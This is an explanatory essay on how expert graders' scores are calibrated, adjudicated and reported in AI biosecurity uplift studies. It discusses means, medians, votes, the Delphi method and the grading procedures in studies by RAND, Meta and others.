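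Some evidence suggests that graders can agree more without becoming more accurate. In the experiment described in *Rater training*, repeated practice made scores more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. Teaching designed to improve accuracy made graders agree more but brought no further gain in accuracy. Status may also affect agreement. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding panel of scientists, patients and other stakeholders whose scores appeared to converge after discussion, while some participants worried about a hierarchy among the reviewers. This is a good reason to let the most senior grader speak last, although it doesn't prove that people deferred to the scientists.

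Studies of training often can't rule this problem out, because they define the correct score as the one a panel of experts agreed on, so "accuracy" partly means sharing that panel's opinions. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, points out that an assessor's personal standards can be useful if they rest on strong evidence. For example, a virologist who keeps objecting to a step that the other graders accept may be the only one who has tried it.

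Organisers can check a trained panel's agreement by bringing in outside experts who took no part in the calibration. Suppose trained panel members differ from one another by an average of 0.6 points, while two outside experts using the same final rubric differ from the panel by 2.1 points. If the outsiders also differ widely from each other, the panel probably relies on rules that it discussed but never wrote down, and adding them to the rubric may help. If the outsiders nearly agree with each other, the panel may have learned a view that other experts don't share. Organisers should also keep the scores from before the first calibration session, because a claim about what experts think needs evidence from experts who haven't yet been trained.

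Outside experts can still share the panel's mistakes, especially if they trained in the same field. Laboratory results are a more independent check, at least for harmless tasks. The plasmid dispute could be settled in a day by preparing one batch of cells and comparing plates from cells given five minutes to recover with plates from cells given an hour. For longer protocols, it is more realistic to carry out a selection, as the UK AI Security Institute does, and the most informative are those on which the panel and the outsiders disagree. The laboratory should also run a protocol that is known to work, to check whether a failure is due to the materials or the person doing the experiment.

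## Settling disagreements between graders

Even a well-calibrated panel with a clear rubric will give some answers conflicting scores. Adjudication turns those scores into a final one. If two graders give a plan 3 and 7 on a nine-point feasibility scale, and a final score of 5 or more reaches the danger threshold, adjudication can determine whether the plan counts as dangerous.

| Procedure | Final score | Reaches the threshold? |
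|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two scores | 5 | Yes |
| Majority vote | One vote each | Undecided |
| Third grader gives 4, take the mean | 4.67 | No |
| Third grader gives 4, take the median | 4 | No |
| Senior expert sides with the higher score | 7 | Yes |
| Discussion to consensus | Probably between 3 and 7 | Depends who persuades whom |
| Drop the plan | None | Not counted |

The mean of the first two scores reaches the threshold even though neither grader thought the plan deserved a 5. Adding a third grader here gives that person the whole decision, because the plan then reaches the threshold only if the third score is at least 5, whether the panel uses the mean, the median or a majority vote.

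### Means, medians and votes

The mean uses all the information in the scores and is the most precise choice when graders' errors are random. If those errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three scores is about 16% noisier than the mean. But one careless or eccentric score can't move the median far.

The median also discounts a lone grader who is right. Suppose two graders give a protocol 8 and a third gives it 1 because one step would destroy the sample. The median is 8 and the mean is 5.67, so the protocol reaches the threshold either way. No formula can distinguish a careless outlier from a well-informed one, so someone has to read the graders' reasons.

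A majority vote can also miss an error that most graders overlook. If three graders each have a 70% chance of classifying a plan correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if the plan has a subtle fatal error that each grader has only a 40% chance of noticing, the majority will reject it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single grader would do.

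*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a paper on labelling test items, warns that majority votes can erase systematic differences between graders. When graders split two to one, the item may be ambiguous or they may be applying different criteria, but the majority verdict alone hides both possibilities.

The number of votes required to approve a plan should depend on whether it is worse to approve an infeasible plan or reject a feasible one. This table is based on three graders who each approve 70% of feasible plans and 10% of infeasible ones.

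| Rule | Feasible plans it catches | Infeasible plans it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approves | 97% | 27% |
| At least two approve | 78% | 3% |
| All three approve | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring only one grader's approval suits a first search for dangerous plans, provided that more graders then read the plans it flags. It would be a very poor way to estimate how many plans are feasible. If 5% of plans were truly feasible, the rule would flag about 31% of all plans, compared with about 7% under a majority vote.

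Votes can also carry different weights. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares discussion with an ordinary majority vote and with a vote that gives more weight to people deemed more expert. Weighting makes sense if organisers can identify the better graders from earlier, checkable work, which is a much stronger basis than job titles or confidence.

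### Calling in another expert

Paying a third expert to grade every answer is expensive, so organisers often use one only for disputed answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model's help. Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

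The researchers called in an extra expert when two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or at least 30 percentage points apart on a likelihood estimate. They then averaged all four to six experts' scores. Setting these limits beforehand was sensible because it stopped anyone from seeking another opinion just because they disliked the first ones. The paper doesn't report how often the experts differed enough to need a third opinion.

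A rule based only on the size of the gap between scores would work less well for a test with a pass mark. If the pass mark is 5, scores of 7 and 10 would bring in a third grader even though both are passes, while scores of 4 and 6 wouldn't, even though one is a fail and the other a pass. Organisers can fix this by also calling a third grader whenever the scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. They should choose the third grader at random or from a list drawn up in advance, and shouldn't reveal the earlier scores.

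In the same study, the result depended on the rule for combining estimates from different kinds of expert. Technical and operational experts each estimated the chance that a complete plan would cause mass casualties. For the biological plans written with the model's help, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below the 4% threshold. Averaging the two would have given 11.1%, nearly three times the threshold.

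Taking the minimum is reasonable if the technical experts saw obstacles that the others couldn't recognise. But it also means that the less worried group's figure is always used, even when that group is wrong. The choice didn't decide the study's overall verdict on biology, because the plans also failed a separate test for material uplift. Still, a more than sevenfold gap between two groups answering the same question is an important finding, and it's good that the researchers published both figures.

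Having a senior expert settle a disagreement is quicker than another round of grading, and the ruling usually comes with a reason. This works well for factual disputes, such as whether an enzyme survives a certain temperature, because the expert can cite evidence that others can check. When graders disagree about how much a flaw matters, it works badly because the final scores in those cases reflect one person's standards, however many graders are on the panel.

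Dropping disputed answers avoids forcing a verdict but can bias the results, because disputed answers are rarely typical. They may include the most original methods, or the only plans plausible enough to dispute. If graders agree that 45 of 50 plans are infeasible but can't agree about the other five, dropping those five gives a feasibility rate of 0%. It's more honest to report a range from 0% (if all five are infeasible) to 10% (if all five are feasible). If the danger threshold lies outside that range, the graders don't need to settle the dispute.

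### Consensus and Delphi

Discussion can correct a grader's mistake, which no formula can do. If one grader overlooked a step on the second page, a colleague can point it out and resolve the disagreement. But graders may also give way because they are tired, outnumbered or junior, and the agreed score doesn't show whether they all believed it was right.

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without requiring agreement. Graders score independently, hear one another's reasons and then score again. Anyone who is still unconvinced can keep their original score, and the organisers combine the final scores by a formula.

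Organisers also need a rule for deciding when the panel is still split. *A Rapid Process for Identifying and Prioritizing Technology-Based Tools* describes one that health researchers used with eight panellists and a nine-point scale. The panel agrees if no more than two people score outside the band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median. It disagrees if at least three people score in the bottom band and at least three in the top band. Any other result is equivocal.

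| | Eight scores | Mean | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel X | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 | Disagreement |
| Panel Y | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 5 | Agreement |

Adding the verdict to the published mean or median takes one word and tells the two panels apart.

### RAND's red-team study

The best-documented use of the Delphi method in a biosecurity test is in a RAND study published in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 teams to write plans for a biological attack. The language models were from summer 2023, so the results are of little use for judging current models, but the grading is still instructive.

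The main experiment had twelve teams of three, and each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and the other was highly experienced with language models but not with biology or operations.

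Eight graders scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a nine-point scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan with a 6 needed "minimal adjustment", but a plan with a 7 needed "moderate adaptation", which sounds like more work for a better plan. This probably mattered little, since none of the final averages was as high as 7, but graders can clear up this sort of confusion by discussing it.

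Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Viability is the geometric mean of the two scores, which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, though both plans have an ordinary mean of 3. Taking the minimum would penalise the second plan more, giving it a 1.

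The graders first scored the plans in their own field, then met in person for two days. For each plan, the grader who had given the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who had given the highest. The others then added any new points. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final score, and the researchers used only these final scores to measure the models' effect.

Plans from the eight main teams with a model had an average viability of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the four teams without one. The estimated effect of having a model was −0.22 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible.

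Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points during formal adjudication, over twice the estimated effect of the models (−0.22). An equal fall for every plan would not change the difference between groups. But if adjudication lowered the scores of plans written with a model by 0.6 points and the others by 0.4, it would account for almost all of the estimated effect. Mouton and colleagues didn't publish the initial scores, so readers can't check whether this happened. They also don't state whether the graders knew which teams had used a model.

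### The plan that skipped the meeting

The team experienced with language models started and finished late, so its plan didn't go through formal adjudication. Only four graders scored it, two from each field. It received the highest viability score of all 15 plans, 5.24. The next highest was 5.11, for a plan that had gone through adjudication.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge the different treatment. As a rough illustration, subtracting 0.50 from the late plan's score gives 4.74, which would put it in second place. Nobody knows whether discussion would have lowered the plan's score by that much, and an average from two graders in each field is noisier than one from four, so the ranking of the top two plans means very little.

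The researchers also argued more broadly that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model, partly because this team did so well and the two inexperienced teams did so badly. This argument is safer, because even an adjusted score of 4.74 is far above the 2.12 and 1.25 that the inexperienced teams scored on the same scenario.

### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation is that discussion made the scores more accurate. Each grader may have noticed different flaws, and when one explains a flaw, all of them can lower their scores. Pointing out a strength may change scores less, because a single fatal error is enough to make a plan fail.

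Experts may also give too much weight to criticism. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research proposals and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones.

Letting the lowest scorer speak first is a less likely explanation. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested speaking order on 1,544 papers submitted to an AI conference. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion of about half the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open the rest. As a result, the opening reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

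Whether a positive or negative reviewer opened the discussion made no detectable difference to the result. The average score across all reviewers rose by 0.01 in both groups. The conference accepted 21% of the papers with a positive opener and 25% of those with a negative one. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. However, these reviewers exchanged written messages and had read replies from the papers' authors. The order might matter more when eight people in a room have to speak in turn.

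The RAND study had no control group, so its results don't establish whether discussion lowered the scores. Organisers could have graders rescore a random selection of the plans alone as a control, and vary who speaks first when graders discuss the rest. If scores fell just as much for the plans rescored alone, the meeting wouldn't be the cause.

Readers also cannot work out how closely RAND's graders agreed. The endnotes describe the graders' backgrounds and explain the t-value, but that value reflects variation between plans, not between graders reading the same plan. The main text states only that the graders were "initially in general agreement" on most cases and that discussion produced modest changes. A half-point change on a nine-point scale would be modest for one plan, but an average change of that size across 14 plans would be more than twice the 0.22 effect under study.

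Mouton and colleagues suggest discussing only plans with major disagreements in future, to save time. If discussion tends to lower scores, though, this would repeat the problem of the late plan on a larger scale. Suppose discussion lowers a plan's score by half a point, and graders discuss 60% of the plans written with a model but only 20% of the others. The plans written with a model would lose 0.2 points more than the others on average, even if they were just as good.

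### Meta's Delphi process

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also reported using the Delphi method. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans. Meta describes using "a robust Delphi process" to reduce bias and variability in the scores, then combining the scores for different stages of each plan into a total. It found no significant uplift from Llama 3.

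That phrase is almost the entire public description of the process. Meta doesn't give the number of graders or rounds, the order of speaking or how much the scores changed. "Delphi" could mean a two-day meeting like RAND's or an anonymous exchange of written comments, and a dissenter would face very different pressure in each. The process is also meant to reduce variability between graders, which is desirable if they correct one another's mistakes but not if they simply move towards the middle.

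### More accurate or only more alike?

There is good evidence that discussion brings scores closer together. In the trial of speaking order, the spread of scores for each paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average hardly changed. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites similar narrowing in reviews of research proposals. But some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, so a long meeting may change few decisions.

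Agreement reached through discussion is meaningful only if a different group would have reached the same conclusion. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewed the quality of medical care, then discussed the cases in pairs. Discussion mainly increased agreement between partners. For overall quality, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 between members of the same pair, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between doctors from different pairs.

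Research on grant panels found the same pattern. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, studied four panels run like those of the NIH. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report an alpha of 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them, compared with 0.08 among individual reviewers. Someone who saw only one panel's final scores would have thought its members were fairly reliable, even though another panel might well have scored the same applications quite differently.

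A small example shows how this can happen when two panels score the same plan.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 4, 6, 8 (mean 6) | 7, 7, 7 (mean 7) |
| Panel 2 | 3, 5, 7 (mean 5) | 4, 4, 4 (mean 4) |

The graders within each panel now agree perfectly, but the gap between the two panels' averages has grown from one point to three. With a danger threshold of 5, both averages originally reached the threshold, but now only one does.

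The strongest evidence for discussion comes from questions with known answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then spent a minute reaching a consensus in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. Answering a second time made little difference by itself, since answers to questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%.

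In this experiment, a single group's consensus was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates. Discussion helped only when the researchers combined answers from several groups, and most biosecurity tests have only one group. Averaging people's private answers after discussion generally worked better than averaging the groups' consensus answers, which favours the Delphi method over forcing agreement. Combining answers from people in different groups also worked better than combining answers from people in the same group, because members of one group had picked up the same errors.

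Results from a question about the Eiffel Tower may not carry over to grading virology protocols, because someone in a random group of five may happen to know a useful fact, whereas four virologists may all share the same gap in their knowledge. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) is closer to grading. It found that discussion made ratings of papers more accurate when measured against experts' verdicts, but the participants were AI models, so the result may not apply to people.

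Discussion seems worth having, especially for catching oversights, but a panel's agreement afterwards is poor evidence that its scores are reliable. An organiser with eight graders could split them into two panels of four, have each panel discuss the answers separately, and average everyone's private final scores. The gap between the two panels' averages would show how much the result depended on who was on the panel, which can't be measured with a single panel of eight.

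### Rules for adjudicating and reporting

1. **Fix the procedure before anyone sees a score.** The plan should name the formula, what triggers a third grader, who that grader will be and whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as reaching it. In the case of the 3 and the 7, an organiser who chose afterwards could get either verdict and defend it.

2. **Calculate agreement from the scores that graders gave before discussion.** A high alpha afterwards may show only that the meeting was persuasive. If a third grader read only the disputed answers, the main agreement figure should come from the original graders, because adding extra scores for the hardest cases changes the mix.

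3. **Treat every answer alike.** A late plan needs the same number of graders and the same discussion as the others. If there isn't time, the fairest comparison uses everyone's initial scores. When only disputed answers get a discussion, organisers should also discuss a random sample of the undisputed ones, to find out whether discussion itself moves scores up or down.

4. **Publish both sets of scores.** STREAM asks developers how they settled differences, but a description of the method doesn't show what it did to the result. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, could study the effect of review meetings at the NIH because the agency had kept the scores from before and after. A biosecurity developer could publish both sets in a few lines.

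| Invented example, 40 plans | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a model | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average without a model | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Average gap between graders | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Plans reaching the threshold | 11 | 6 |

In this example, discussion doubled alpha but also halved the model's apparent benefit, from 0.8 points to 0.4. A reader who saw only the right-hand column would not know that the benefit had changed. The initial scores aren't necessarily better, but a conclusion that holds for both sets of scores is much safer than one that depends on the discussion.

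5. **Keep the dissents.** The record should include each grader's initial score, final score and reason for any change. *NIH peer review* reports that, of the reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion, only 43% also changed their scores for individual criteria. For the rest, the criterion scores don't show which argument changed their minds. Biosecurity graders who change a total should therefore have to change the relevant criterion too, or explain why not. A grader who still objects at the end should be able to write a short dissent, even if the details are too hazardous to publish. The developer can then report that one of four graders considered the plan feasible, and an outside reviewer with permission to read the plan can look into why.
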